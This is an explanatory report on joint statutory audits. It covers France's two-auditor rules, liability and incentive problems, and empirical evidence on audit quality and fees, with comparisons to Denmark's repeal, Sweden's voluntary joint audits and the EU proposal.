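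H3C claims that the vast majority of joint audits are now balanced and effective, but gives no figures. Its 2022 briefing in English acknowledges that inspectors had found problems with cross-reviews. Inspecting the records is more useful for finding an auditor who read nothing than one who read everything and chose not to object.

### When the auditors disagree

If the auditors cannot agree on who should do what, they first try to settle this between themselves. They can then ask the president of their regional professional body to conciliate, or both presidents if the auditors belong to different regions.

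Neither auditor can overrule the other on the accounts. If they still disagree at the end of the audit, each gives its own conclusion and reasons in the shared report. They must also speak to management and the board together, even about their disagreements, which makes it harder for the client to tell them different things.

This arrangement prevents one form of opinion shopping, because the company cannot publish the favourable opinion and withhold the other. But a disagreement becomes public only if it lasts until the auditors sign. If one auditor objects in March and gives in before signing in April, shareholders see an ordinary shared opinion.

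### What each auditor is liable for

French civil liability is individual, so an auditor pays for harm its own fault caused. Unless the report records a disagreement, however, both auditors are presumed to hold the opinion they signed, so a court may find that both committed the same fault. H3C explains that if both faults contributed to the loss, the victim can claim the full amount from either auditor, who can then recover the other's share.

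Suppose investors lose €10 million and the two firms are equally at fault. The investors can collect all €10 million from one firm, which can then recover €5 million from the other. This protects investors if one firm cannot pay, but as long as both can, each expects to bear only half the damages. Each firm therefore still has an incentive to free-ride, and liability insurance further weakens the effect of damages.

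Disciplinary liability deals with free-riding more directly than a civil claim, which requires a loss. H2A assesses each auditor's conduct separately and can punish a firm for neglecting its cross-review. The financial markets regulator, the AMF, can also impose personal penalties in some cases. In 2023 the Conseil d'État confirmed that an auditor who signs the report cannot ignore how the audit was done.

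The rules also give each auditor a reason to dissent openly. An auditor that records a different opinion in the report is no longer presumed to share the other auditor's view, so it has a better defence if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

### How much of the audit gets two checks

Both firms assess the risks, review the accounts as a whole at the end, and are responsible for the audit opinion. For most individual items, the only second check is the cross-review, in which each firm reviews the other's work.

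The earlier example, in which each auditor had a 0.2 chance of being captured, can show how much this matters. Let c be the probability that an uncaptured reviewer notices a flaw that its captured colleague let through. If the captures are independent, a flaw in one firm's part of the work survives with probability

0.2 × (1 − 0.8c).

If the review catches nothing, c is 0 and the flaw survives with probability 0.2, as it would with a single auditor. A perfect review lowers this to 0.04, the same as if both firms had done all the work. If the reviewer notices half the flaws it would have found by doing the work itself, the probability is 0.12.

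A reviewing firm will rarely come close to catching every problem because it mostly sees evidence that the other firm chose to collect. The file may show an unrealistic assumption in a property valuation, but it may not show that stock is missing from a warehouse nobody visited.

If the firms exchange work in the third year and the second firm takes over the stock audit, it gets another chance to check the stock because it can visit the warehouse itself. By then, however, it has also signed the opinions for the first two years and may be reluctant to contradict them, as in the sequence that Moore and colleagues describe.

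### Protecting an auditor who resists management

H3C argues that long terms make auditors more independent because a client cannot dismiss an auditor for objecting to its decisions. This protection is weaker near the end of a term, when the auditor may want the client to reappoint it. Under a 2023 ruling, an auditor whose client withholds the fee must still give an opinion on the accounts unless it has legitimate grounds to resign, and it can take legal action to recover the money.

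The two auditors' terms usually end in different years. H3C values this mainly for continuity, since the remaining auditor can help the new one understand the company, but it may also discourage the company from retaliating against an auditor who objects to its accounting. For example, one auditor's term might end in 2027 and the other's in 2030. If the first objects to an accounting practice in 2026, the company can replace it the next year, but the second knows about the objection and stays until 2030. However, staggered terms also let the company replace a difficult auditor while keeping an accommodating one.

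H3C also expects a second auditor to strengthen the first one's position in a dispute with management. The best-known example is the media group Vivendi Universal in the early 2000s. According to a 2010 paper by Piot and Schatt, quoted in Forvis Mazars' *The case for joint audit* (2021), Arthur Andersen stayed silent about how Vivendi had accounted for acquiring a stake in the broadcaster BSkyB. The other auditor, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with the support of the financial market authorities. Forvis Mazars is an audit firm outside the Big Four and benefits from the French rule. One successful case also cannot show how often both auditors stay silent.

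France's audit regulator, H2A, lets joint auditors stay longer than single auditors because it reasons that a second auditor guards against the risk of familiarity with management. A single auditor of a public interest entity must leave after 10 years, or after 16 if it wins a new tender at the 10-year point. If the company has had two auditors from the start, each may stay for 24 years without that tender, as long as the company follows a renewal procedure at the end of each term. H2A's reasoning may be too optimistic, since two firms that work with the same managers for two decades can both become familiar with them.

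The client can also favour one auditor over the other, because it helps set the division of fees and the thresholds allow an uneven split. On a total fee of €10 million, moving from an equal split to 60/40 shifts €1 million from one firm to the other, and H3C still presumes that the work is balanced. If the auditors and management cannot agree on fees, the president of the regional professional body has three months to conciliate, after which either side can take the dispute to the regulator.

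A company can also reward an accommodating firm with audits of its subsidiaries, many of which need only one auditor, or with work outside the audit. H3C confirms that a company may give other permitted services to whichever of its auditors it prefers, without dividing the work equally. The auditors must tell each other about such offers, so each can see what the other stands to gain.

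## France: what the second auditor buys and costs

Every listed company in France has two auditors, so researchers cannot compare French joint audits with French single audits. Instead, they compare French companies with foreign ones, or French companies that chose different pairs of audit firms. The comparisons with foreign companies mostly find that French audits cost more while the accounts look about the same. The comparisons between pairs contradict one another.

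### Judging an audit from the outside

Researchers rarely see auditors argue with management, so they look for signs of a weak audit in the published accounts and audit reports. The most common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the differences between a company's profit and its cash flow. For example, if a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards this year's profit although the cash arrives next year. Most accruals are ordinary, but managers who want a higher profit can create them by booking sales early or overvaluing stock. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate a company's normal accruals and treat the rest as abnormal.

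Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality*, use a simple model. They assume that a company's working capital (mainly stock and unpaid customer invoices, less unpaid supplier bills) grows in step with its sales. The abnormal part in year t is

WCₜ − (WCₜ₋₁ / Sₜ₋₁) × Sₜ

where WC is working capital and S is sales. Dividing the result by total assets makes companies of different sizes comparable. Suppose sales rise from €1,000 million to €1,100 million while working capital rises from €100 million to €140 million. The model predicts working capital of €110 million, so €30 million is abnormal. For a company with assets of €1,500 million, that is 2 percent of assets.

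The €30 million could come from invented profit or from a retailer filling its warehouse before opening new shops. Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß (2018), in *Joint Audits*, use abnormal accruals but acknowledge the common criticism that such models separate manipulated accruals poorly from normal ones. A measure based on working capital also misses some of the largest judgements in the accounts, such as the value of an acquired business.

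Another sign of a weak audit is a profit that only just beats an earnings benchmark, usually last year's profit. Investors expect profits to rise, and unusually many companies report tiny increases. A company that earned €100 million last year and reports €101 million this year may really have grown by 1 percent, or it may have inflated its figures in a way that a strict auditor might have stopped.

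A third measure is how often auditors issue going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not be able to stay in business. Clients dislike these warnings, so a captured auditor has a reason to withhold them. This measure is more closely related to capture than the other two, but a high number of warnings can also result from weaker companies or overly cautious auditors. Checking which companies later failed would help separate these explanations.

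None of the three measures can identify capture by itself. An auditor who misses inflated inventory figures leaves the same accruals in the accounts as one who notices them and keeps quiet. If the managers are honest, a captured auditor leaves no sign.

### French companies and their European peers

Garcia-Blandon and colleagues studied non-financial companies in the S&P Europe 350, an index of large European companies, from 2009 to 2016. Their sample had 2,013 company-years from 16 countries, including 282 company-years from France. The absolute value of abnormal accruals averaged 2.0 percent of assets in France and 2.6 percent elsewhere.

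Much of this gap could come from differences between the companies. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues therefore adjusted for size, profitability, debt, past losses, growth, market valuation, ownership, American listings, industry and year. They also estimated how likely companies were to beat last year's profit by 2 percent or less, adjusting for size, market value, age, bankruptcy risk, industry and year.

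| French companies compared with | Difference in abnormal accruals, in percentage points of assets | Odds of just beating last year's profit, relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 other countries | −0.47 | 2.4 times |
| The same, without Britain and Ireland | −0.76 | 2.3 times |
| Six countries with a legal tradition like France's | −0.38 | 2.1 times |

All three accrual estimates favour France, but only the one that leaves out Britain and Ireland is statistically significant, and the other two could easily be due to chance. The benchmark results all count against France and are all significant. If a comparable foreign company had a 5 percent chance of just beating last year's profit, a French company with odds 2.4 times as high would have a chance of about 11 percent. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues describe the benchmark results as the first evidence that joint audits might be associated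 with lower quality.

The accrual result is weaker evidence of "no difference" than it appears. In the comparison across all countries, the 95 percent confidence interval for French accruals runs from about 1.07 percentage points below the others to 0.14 points above. The average elsewhere was 2.6 percent, so the data are consistent with French accruals anywhere from about 40 percent lower to 5 percent higher.

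Manipulation may not explain the benchmark result. Sales growth varied less among the French companies than among the others, and the benchmark model did not adjust for this. Companies with steady sales may also have steady profits, which naturally produce more small increases. Comparing small increases with small decreases would be a better test, because steady profits should make both more common, while manipulation should turn decreases into increases.

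Garcia-Blandon and colleagues also used the index's membership as of September 2017. Their sample therefore omits companies that had collapsed or left the index before then, and a captured auditor could have done the most harm at companies like these.

A larger sample would not solve the main problem with comparing countries. Every listed French company has joint auditors and almost none of the foreign ones do, so the comparison measures

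effect of joint audits + effect of everything else that is different about France.

If joint audits lowered abnormal accruals by 1% of assets while other features of French business raised them by the same amount, a study comparing France with other countries would find no difference, even though the joint audits worked. Comparing France only with similar countries reduces this distortion but does not remove it. Italy, for example, has a similar legal tradition but had different rules on changing audit firms.

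Other comparisons of accruals found no clear difference either. *Joint audits*, by André and Schatt, describes a study the two published with Broye and Pong of 210 French, 279 British and 142 Italian companies from 2007 to 2011. The study found no sign that French audits were better. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, lists two more studies with the same result, one of French and German companies from 2008 to 2012 and the other of French, German and Danish companies from 2005 to 2009.

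In their review, Dijkgraaf and colleagues conclude that joint audits do not affect the technical quality of audits. The studies do not justify so strong a conclusion, because failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. When findings conflicted, they gave more weight to studies in journals with a higher impact factor, which measures how often a journal is cited, not how well a study isolates the effect of joint audits. They also report no negative findings, but their list of studies does not include Garcia-Blandon and colleagues.

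*Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) offers more favourable evidence. In a large sample of European companies, the higher fees in France coincided with lower audit risk, broadly the risk that auditors approve accounts containing a serious error. The auditors' tendency to issue going-concern opinions supported the same conclusion. Biswas and colleagues interpret the higher fees as payment for more work and better audits. Their study also relies on the French requirement to identify the effect, so other differences between France and its neighbours could explain part of the result.

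The evidence does not establish whether the French requirement makes audits better or worse. Accruals show no clear difference, while the evidence on companies narrowly beating last year's profit counts against joint audits and the evidence on going-concern opinions counts in their favour. The going-concern result deserves some extra weight because auditors form those opinions themselves, whereas accruals and small profit increases start with management.

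### Which two firms, and who does how much

Studies that compare French companies with one another avoid the differences between countries. But all of these companies have joint auditors, so the studies can show only which kind of joint audit works better.

*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) used accounts from 2003 and looked only at abnormal accruals that raised profit. These were smaller at companies with one Big Four auditor than at companies with none, and smallest at companies with two. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' prediction that pairing a large firm with a small one produces weaker evidence than pairing two large firms.

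Two other French studies in the Dutch review found the opposite. Lobo and colleagues (2017) studied goodwill, the amount companies had paid for other businesses above the value of those businesses' identifiable assets. When a business does badly, its owner should write the goodwill down. From 2006 to 2009, companies with one Big Four auditor and one smaller one were more likely than companies with two Big Four auditors to do this when economic conditions called for it, and they explained their write-downs more openly. Marmousez (2009) studied accounts from 2003, as Francis and colleagues did, but measured whether companies demanded stronger proof for good news than for bad. By this measure, companies with two Big Four auditors reported less cautiously.

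Marmousez suggests that two Big Four firms use comparable methods and have similar reputations at stake, so each is more likely to rely on the other and do less work itself. Such a pair would be prone to free-riding and, because their methods are similar, to missing the same errors. A smaller firm may have fewer resources but be more likely to question a method that all the large firms share. The study cannot confirm this explanation because its data came from the accounts, not from observing how the auditors worked.

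*Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting*, published in June 2026, uses a much larger sample of 440 non-financial companies in France, Morocco and Tunisia from 2014 to 2023. About four fifths of its 4,400 company-years are French. It sorts the auditors into six types of pair, according to whether each audit firm belongs to the Big Four, another international network or neither. Most types did not differ significantly in audit quality, either within or between countries, and including an industry specialist mostly made no difference.

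That study suggests that mandatory joint audits may reduce the variation in quality between pairs of auditors. This would be useful if the weaker firm had improved to match the stronger one, but the stronger firm may instead have done less. The study includes no companies with a single auditor for comparison, so it cannot show which happened.

Companies also choose their own pairs of auditors. Francis and colleagues found that companies with less family control and more widely spread shareholders were more likely to hire a Big Four firm, and especially likely to hire two. Such companies may report more carefully because outside investors watch them, whoever audits them, so a comparison of auditor pairs is partly a comparison of companies. A pair of Big Four firms will look better than it is if careful companies choose it, and may look worse if companies with complicated accounts do.

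Changes in the rules may also explain some of the disagreement. The 2003 accounts used in some studies predate the standard on sharing the work and the numerical thresholds, so those studies may include audits to which a small firm contributed little.

Haak and colleagues studied how audit quality and fees vary with the division of work between the two auditors, which the regulator wants to be balanced. They used 2009 to 2012 data on large and mid-sized companies in French stock indices, and estimated each auditor's share of the work from its share of the fees. A more even split was associated with lower audit quality and higher fees.

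They measured quality by abnormal accruals and by the digits in reported profits. Rounding a profit of €19.9 million up to €20.0 million changes the second digit from nine to zero. If many companies do this, their profits will have too many zeros and too few nines as second digits compared with Benford's law, a rule for how often each digit appears in many kinds of data. The digit test catches small cosmetic changes that an accrual model may miss, but it applies to a group of companies and cannot show which one rounded its profit.

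If Haak and colleagues are right, the French rule requiring a balanced division of work between the two auditors makes audits worse. The reason could be free-riding, or the difficulty of coordinating two teams when neither is in charge. They add that a very unequal joint audit resembles a single audit, so the result may also count against joint audits in general. But the resemblance is limited, because even a firm that does a tenth of the work has to sign the opinion and can object.

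*Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), a newer study of 347 non-financial listed companies in France and Morocco, did not find the same pattern. It also used fee shares to measure how auditors divided the work. In France, the division of work had no significant relationship with quality or audit report delays, but unequal splits were associated with higher fees. In Morocco, unequal splits were associated with lower quality, higher fees and longer delays.

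Fee shares are a rough guide to each firm's share of the work in both studies. If one firm charges €200 an hour, the other charges €100, and they split the fee equally, the cheaper firm works twice as many hours. The French evidence is therefore too weak to show that an equal split harms audits, but it gives little support to the regulator's assumption that a balanced split improves them.

### How much more French companies pay

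The evidence on cost is more consistent than the evidence on quality. André and Schatt report that French companies paid on average 34.9 percent more in audit fees than British companies and 61.3 percent more than Italian ones.

These figures are already adjusted for features of the client, such as its size, and features of the audit. André and Schatt also adjusted for changes of auditor and for other services the auditor sold to the client. They reasoned that fees should be higher where auditors face a greater risk of legal liability. That risk was greater in Britain than in France or Italy, so they expected that without joint audits, French fees would be lower than British fees and similar to Italian ones.

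If this reasoning is right, the comparison with Britain understates the cost of joint audits, and the Italian figure is more accurate. The two estimates imply that British companies paid about 20 percent more for audits than Italian ones, which fits the expected effect of liability. But the Italian figure may also reflect Italy's different rules for changing audit firms.

French companies paid more with every kind of auditor pair. Those with no Big Four auditor paid a little over 50 percent more than British or Italian companies without one. Those with one Big Four auditor paid about 25 percent more than British companies with a Big Four auditor, and about 55 percent more than Italian ones. For French companies with two, the differences were about 40 and 80 percent. Deng and colleagues had predicted that two big firms together would charge less than one. These figures suggest the opposite,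 unless other conditions in France raise fees enough to hide the saving.

Other estimates vary widely.

| Source | What it compares or reports | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| André and Schatt | French companies with British and Italian ones, 2007–2011 | 34.9% and 61.3% |
| IFAC | 110 large and mid-sized French companies with Britain's FTSE 100, 2017 | 10% to 28%, except for the very largest |
| Willekens and colleagues (2019), in the Dutch review | European non-financial companies with joint auditors and with one auditor | 53.4% |
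| Dijkgraaf and colleagues, interviews | Audit firms' own estimates | 5% to 20% |
| Dijkgraaf and colleagues, interviews | Clients' estimates | 30% to 40%, in some cases 50% |
| Mazars | Fee budgets of two French groups | 2.5% to 5% |

IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, also calculated audit fees as a percentage of revenue from 2013 to 2018. Its briefing put the French average at about twice the level in Germany, Spain and Italy. This comparison is less careful than André and Schatt's because a percentage of revenue does not adjust for a company's complexity. Willekens and colleagues did hold other factors constant, and found an even larger difference of 162 percent for banks and other financial companies.

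The lowest estimates come from audit firms. Mazars, which benefits from the French rule, based its figure on two groups in the middle of the CAC 40, France's main share index. Its budgets may be accurate for groups of that size, since coordination between firms matters less when each already has a large team to coordinate. But the budgets cannot show what smaller companies pay. The French regulator also told the Dutch researchers that the extra cost was minor, but it had not studied fees.

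Studies of audit fees within France differ on how much a second Big Four auditor costs. Gonthier-Besacier and Schatt (2007), in *Determinants of audit fees for French quoted firms*, studied 127 non-financial companies in 2002 and found that those with two Big Four auditors paid significantly lower fees for their size than the others. Audousset-Coulier (2015), using data from 2002 and 2003, estimated that, compared with companies that had no Big Four auditor, fees were 38.5 percent higher for those with one and 45.9 percent higher for those with two, but the difference between one and two was not significant.

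Later studies also disagree about how the choice of auditors affects fees. *France's joint-audit requirement and audit fees*, which covers 130 listed companies from 2004 to 2006, reports a larger fee premium with two large auditors than with one. In *Audit fees in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), which covers 349 French companies from 2014 to 2023, fees were highest with two Big Four firms, but not significantly higher than with one Big Four firm and another international firm. The fee differences between auditor pairings narrowed as company size increased.

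Large and complicated companies tend to hire large audit firms, so these results depend on how well each study adjusts for size and complexity. Haak and colleagues mention earlier research on unlisted companies, which found that clients of the largest audit firms would have paid more elsewhere. A high fee may therefore be due more to the client's size and complexity than to its choice of audit firm.

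The evidence supports the claim that French companies pay more for audits, and all but the largest probably pay substantially more. It is less certain how much of the difference joint audits cause, because the cost comparisons between countries have the same problem as the quality comparisons. A premium of 35 percent is a reasonable estimate of how much more French companies paid than British ones, but not of how much more a British company would pay if it hired a second auditor.

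### What the extra fee pays for

A higher fee may not provide more protection. The second firm may do tests that a single firm would have skipped, or both firms may attend the same meetings and charge for them. Each may also add a premium for the risk that the other makes a mistake. Published fees do not show which of these happened. Records of hours worked would at least show whether a higher fee reflects more hours or a higher price per hour.

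The audit firms that Dijkgraaf and colleagues interviewed attributed the extra 5 to 20 percent in cost to work that both firms do, including a broad review of the accounts, the most important disputed issues, client meetings and reading each other's files. Some of this work is the second check that joint audits are meant to provide. If the duplicated work added 5 to 20 percent to the cost of a single audit, French fees would still be 12 to 28 percent above British ones for other reasons, on André and Schatt's figures. Risk premiums and other French conditions might explain some of the remainder.

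Two studies find higher audit fees in France but draw opposite conclusions. André and Schatt see no improvement in accruals and conclude that joint audits are not worth the cost, though they allow for benefits that accruals do not capture. Biswas and colleagues find lower audit risk and conclude that the higher fees pay for extra effort. Both could be right if the extra work makes auditors more willing to issue warnings but has little effect on working capital.

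### When clients cannot choose a single firm

A company may also bear a cost that fees do not include, because it may have to give part of its audit to a firm it would not have chosen. Guo, Koch and Zhu (2017) estimated this cost in *Joint audit, audit market structure, and consumer surplus*. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays.

Suppose a client values an audit by its favourite firm at €100,000 and pays €60,000 for it, a surplus of €40,000. It would value the same audit by its second choice at €80,000. If the client must give the second firm 40 percent of the work at the same total fee, the audit is worth 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 80,000 = €92,000, and the surplus falls to €32,000. With an equal split it falls to €30,000. The client recovers some of the loss if the two firms are worth more together than separately, for instance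 because each knows a different part of the business.

Guo and colleagues could not observe these values directly, so they inferred them from the pairs of auditors that French companies chose. Their model assumes that each company picks the auditors it values most after taking account of the fee. They then applied the inferred preferences to the British market, using data from 2006 to 2012.

In the model, requiring joint audits in Britain substantially reduced consumer surplus. The loss was slightly larger when at least one firm had to come from outside the Big Four. It was largest when the two firms had to split the work equally, because clients that would otherwise have paired a Big Four firm with a smaller one did not trust the smaller firm with half the audit and chose two Big Four firms instead. Smaller firms therefore gained market share only if the rules did not require an equal split.

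A balanced split between the two auditors is supposed to make the second check genuine, but it also discourages large companies from hiring a smaller second firm. In Garcia-Blandon and colleagues' sample, 52 percent of the French companies had two Big Four auditors.

The estimate depends on British companies having the same preferences as French ones, although French companies had decades to get used to joint audits. A more basic limitation is that it counts only what the audited companies want, even though investors and lenders also rely on the audit. If a company values an audit firm because it asks few difficult questions, having to hire a stricter one lowers the company's surplus but helps its investors. Some of the measured loss could therefore be the intended effect of the rule.

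Joint audits may also keep more large audit firms in business. IFAC counts six in France, the Big Four plus Mazars and Grant Thornton. According to the Dutch review, Kermiche and Piot (2018) found that Mazars survived as a major national firm because of the French requirement. The regulator told the Dutch researchers that the Big Four earned 72 percent of fees for auditing French public interest entities in 2018, compared with 90 percent across the European Union. But Willekens and colleagues found that the Big Four's share of fees in France from 2013 to 2017 was similar to their share elsewhere. Having more firms would make it easier to replace an auditor who is too close to management, but also one who is too strict.

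### What the French studies can show about capture

Preventing capture was one of the original reasons for the law. The regulator told the Dutch researchers that the parliamentary debates of June 1965 and June 1966 presented a second auditor as a way to reduce the risk of collusion between a single auditor and management. More than fifty years later, the regulator still made this argument but had not tested whether joint audits affect quality.

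Studies of accruals could easily miss a real reduction in capture. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, a second auditor lowered the probability that the client had captured every auditor from 20 to 12 percent, a reduction of two fifths. If full capture adds 2 percentage points of assets to a company's abnormal accruals, the second auditor would lower the average by only 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 points. The comparison by Garcia-Blandon and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 points or more, so it would probably report no significant effect from a reduction of this size.

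The regulator and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, point out that France has had relatively few large accounting scandals. This fits the idea that two auditors are harder to capture, but there are too few scandals in any country for a reliable comparison. The count also excludes any case where a company captured both its auditors and nobody found out.

In the experiment in *Who's Watching?*, auditors working under a joint audit were the least sceptical, and those who expected a review inside their own firm were the most sceptical. This suggests that internal review could make auditors more careful without a second firm. But an internal reviewer works for the same firm and so shares its interest in keeping the client. The experiment tested how review affects judgement, but because the auditors had no real client to lose, it did not test whether a second firm can withstand pressure over fees.

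The French evidence on capture therefore favors neither the law's supporters nor its critics. The going-concern results of Biswas and colleagues are the most relevant, because a captured auditor might withhold a going-concern warning. But lower audit risk could also come from extra work by auditors who were never under pressure.

Researchers could test the question more directly by following auditors after they object. French fee shares are already available for both firms in a pair, so researchers could check whether an auditor that insisted on a correction or a going-concern warning later lost part of its fee, or its next six-year term, to its partner. They could then compare these losses with those of single auditors who object in other countries. If joint auditors lose just as much, the second firm has not made the first one safer from retaliation.

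## Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom: joint audit dropped, chosen and proposed

In Denmark, researchers can compare joint audits with single audits, which they cannot do within France. Denmark required listed companies to have two auditors until the end of 2004, then let each company decide. The rule changed for all listed companies on the same day, so researchers can compare the same companies before and after. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can study almost as if they had. It is imperfect because each company chose whether to keep its second auditor.

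### The Danish duty and the "lunch auditors"

Sources differ on when Denmark began requiring joint audits. IFAC dates the requirement to the Danish Companies Act of 1930. H3C reports that joint audits appeared in the 1930s, after financial scandals, but that the law did not require them at listed companies until 1973. On either date, Danish companies had decades to get used to having two auditors.

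Denmark never made a binding rule on how the two firms should share the work. A 1995 note recommended that both take part in planning, risk assessment, testing, cross-review and reporting, but it set no minimum share, and unequal divisions became common in the 1990s. The extreme case was the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the audit plan and the summary note, and signed the opinion after the other firm had done the whole audit. According to H3C, such cases were apparently not widespread, but the nickname became associated with joint audits in general.

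Milder imbalance was widespread. Thinggaard and Kiertzner (2008), which Dijkgraaf and colleagues review, found in 2002 data that one firm did at least 80 percent of the audit at half of the companies. The French regulator would presume all of these audits unbalanced. A firm that does a fifth of the work will rarely know what to object to unless it reads the other firm's files closely.

The duty also did not stop companies from changing auditors often. Nordisk Fjer, the company at the centre of one Danish accounting scandal, changed its accounting principles 32 times between 1984 and 1990, and its auditors eight times.

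The Danish Parliament passed a law in 2001 that made the second auditor optional, a change H3C links to an earlier financial scandal at a major listed company. The official reason was cost, and IFAC quotes the act as calling the duty an "unnecessary financial burden on companies". The law took effect on 1 January 2005. That year, 68 percent of listed companies had a single auditor, rising to 78 percent in 2006, 82 percent in 2007 and 98 percent in 2019. The Copenhagen exchange has about 200 companies, so around four still have two auditors.

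Companies in Kuwait also switched quickly to single auditors after the country ended its joint audit requirement, according to *Abolition of mandated joint‐audit requirements*, a study of 132 non-financial companies listed there from 2015 to 2019. French companies might behave differently. Most of those that spoke to Dijkgraaf and colleagues said they would keep two auditors even if the law no longer required it, because a single audit would be hard to explain to investors. But only a handful of companies answered, and Danish companies gave up their long custom of joint audits within a few years of being allowed to choose.

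### What happened to fees and accounts

Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied non-financial listed companies in Denmark from 2002 to 2010, covering the last three years of mandatory joint audits and the six years after the requirement ended. According to a summary by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, companies with joint auditors paid around 10 to 25 percent more for their audits than companies with a single auditor. Joint audits were not significantly associated with abnormal accruals, and tests of whether companies only just beat an earnings benchmark did not change that result.

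The Danish researchers Claus Holm and Frank Thinggaard examined the same change in three papers, two of which deal with fees. In the third, *From joint to single audits* (2018), they surveyed finance directors and analysed abnormal accruals, comparing audits by a single big firm with joint audits that included one or two big firms.

| Study | Years | Fees | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesage and colleagues (2017) | 2002–2010 | Joint audits cost 10–25% more, but the gap faded after three years | No significant difference in abnormal accruals |
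| Holm and Thinggaard (2014) | 2005–2006 | Companies that switched to one auditor got a discount, in the first year only, and only if one firm had dominated the joint audit | Not studied |
| Holm and Thinggaard (2016) | 2005–2008 | No general difference, but a big firm cost more when paired with a small one that took under 25% of the fee | Not studied |
| Holm and Thinggaard (2018) | 2005–2008 | Not studied | No difference in abnormal accruals, and most finance directors saw none |

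Discounts would explain the fading gap in fees better than the cost of coordinating two firms, because that cost should last as long as the joint audit does. An audit firm that already did most of the work had a good reason to offer a low price in 2005 to get the rest, and could raise the price later. The fee result is also fragile, because the three researchers behind the 2017 study found no significant difference in fees in a 2012 working paper covering the same years.

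Even the upper estimate of 25 percent is below the premium over British fees that André and Schatt reported for France. Other conditions in France may account for some of that premium, or Danish second auditors may have charged little because they did so little. Clients paid the most when the second firm was small and had a minor share of the audit. Dijkgraaf and colleagues attribute the higher cost of these very uneven pairs to free-riding by the small firm, which made the big firm use additional resources.

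The finding that quality did not change needs careful reading, because the second audit at many Danish companies had been minimal. A second auditor who never opens the other's files adds no protection against a given flaw, so removing that auditor changes nothing. The Danish studies therefore mostly compare a single working auditor with a working auditor plus a minor partner. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if France, with its thresholds and file reviews, dropped joint audits.

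Denmark ended its joint audit duty in 2005, the same year that listed groups across the European Union had to adopt international accounting standards. A change in accounting rules can shift accruals by itself, which makes the effect of ending the duty harder to isolate. Having joint auditors was so closely correlated with using the new standards that Lesage and colleagues also tested companies on the old and new standards separately.

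The sample was also small. If 82 percent of about 200 listed companies had one auditor in 2007, only about 36 still had two, and those companies had chosen to keep both. Going-concern warnings were too rare in Denmark for Lesage and colleagues to use.

The survey of finance directors has a different weakness. They know the audit from the inside, but they are also the people an auditor is supposed to resist. A finance director who rates one auditor as highly as two may be right about quality, or may have found both audits equally undemanding. Investors are better judges of what a second auditor was worth to them. El Hamdi's master's thesis, which used French companies as the control group, found that investors reacted positively to the Danish repeal. This is weak evidence, and investors may have welcomed the savings without having any view on capture.

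### Sweden: companies that volunteer

Joint audits were voluntary for most companies in Sweden, and enough companies chose them for researchers to compare companies with one auditor to those with two. Zerni, Haapamäki, Järvinen and Niemi (2012) did this for listed and private companies, using data from 2001 to 2007. Their study and one of just 32 Egyptian companies were the only two in the review by Dijkgraaf and colleagues that found a positive effect on audit quality.

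Swedish companies with joint auditors had lower abnormal accruals and reported more cautiously. They also had better credit ratings and a lower forecast risk of becoming insolvent within a year. They paid the highest audit fees, followed by companies with a single Big Four auditor, then those with a single smaller auditor.

A company that pays for an audit firm it doesn't need may be unusual in other ways. Suppose auditors have no effect at all, and abnormal accruals average 2 percent of assets at carefully run companies and 4 percent at careless ones. If 80 percent of the companies that volunteer for joint audits are careful, their average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 percent. If only 40 percent of the other companies are careful, their average is 3.2 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups would find accruals a quarter lower under joint audits, entirely because more of the volunteers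 were careful.

Zerni and colleagues tried to address this with propensity score matching. They used each company's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to choose joint auditors, then compared each company that had chosen them with one that was about as likely to but had a single Big Four auditor. Matching removes differences that appear in the data, such as size, but not differences in how honest the managers are, unless honesty correlates with something the researchers measured. They could also use it only for private companies, because Sweden had too few listed ones to find close matches.

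There are good reasons to suspect such hidden differences. Academic experts consulted by Dijkgraaf and colleagues suggested that a company with sound accounts could hire two auditors to signal its quality. A company with a strict audit committee may also be more willing to pay for a second firm than one whose managers control the audit budget. The better credit ratings fit this explanation, since the Swedish credit bureau based them on factors such as financial ratios, payment complaints and ownership, and hiring a second auditor does not make a company pay its bills on time.

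Choosing a joint audit voluntarily does not rule out capture either. Some of the listed companies with joint auditors bought all their consulting and other non-audit services from the firm with the smaller share of the audit fee. That may have been a sensible way to keep consulting apart from the main audit, but it also meant that the second auditor could lose more than its audit fee if it annoyed the client.

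Zerni and colleagues report that, when they wrote, Swedish financial companies had to have joint audits and the country's financial supervisor appointed the second auditor. This removes one weakness of the French and Danish systems, where the company plays a large part in choosing both firms. An auditor appointed by the supervisor has less reason to please management. The comparison of voluntary joint audits cannot show whether the Swedish rule worked, and none of the Danish or French studies could test a similar one.

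A second auditor may bring some of the same benefit without coming from a second firm. *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners* studied listed Finnish and Swedish companies where two partners from the same firm led the audit together. Audit quality appeared higher than with one partner, at no higher fee, when the two worked in the same office and the client seemed harder than usual to audit. When they worked in different offices, quality was no better, but fees were slightly lower. However, the second partner, like an internal reviewer, has the same interest as the first in keeping the client.

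### Brussels: a second seat for smaller firms

The European Commission proposed compulsory joint audits in its 2010 Green Paper on audit policy after the financial crisis. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, it mainly wanted to break the Big Four's hold on the market. If large companies had to hire two firms, a smaller firm could work beside a bigger one and gain the experience to compete for such audits later. Velte (2017) notes that the Commission envisaged pairing a Big Four firm with a second-tier one. This aim had little to do with preventing capture. The Commission also worried about the effects of a Big Four firm collapsing, as Arthur Andersen had. A company with joint auditors would still have one firm that knew its accounts.

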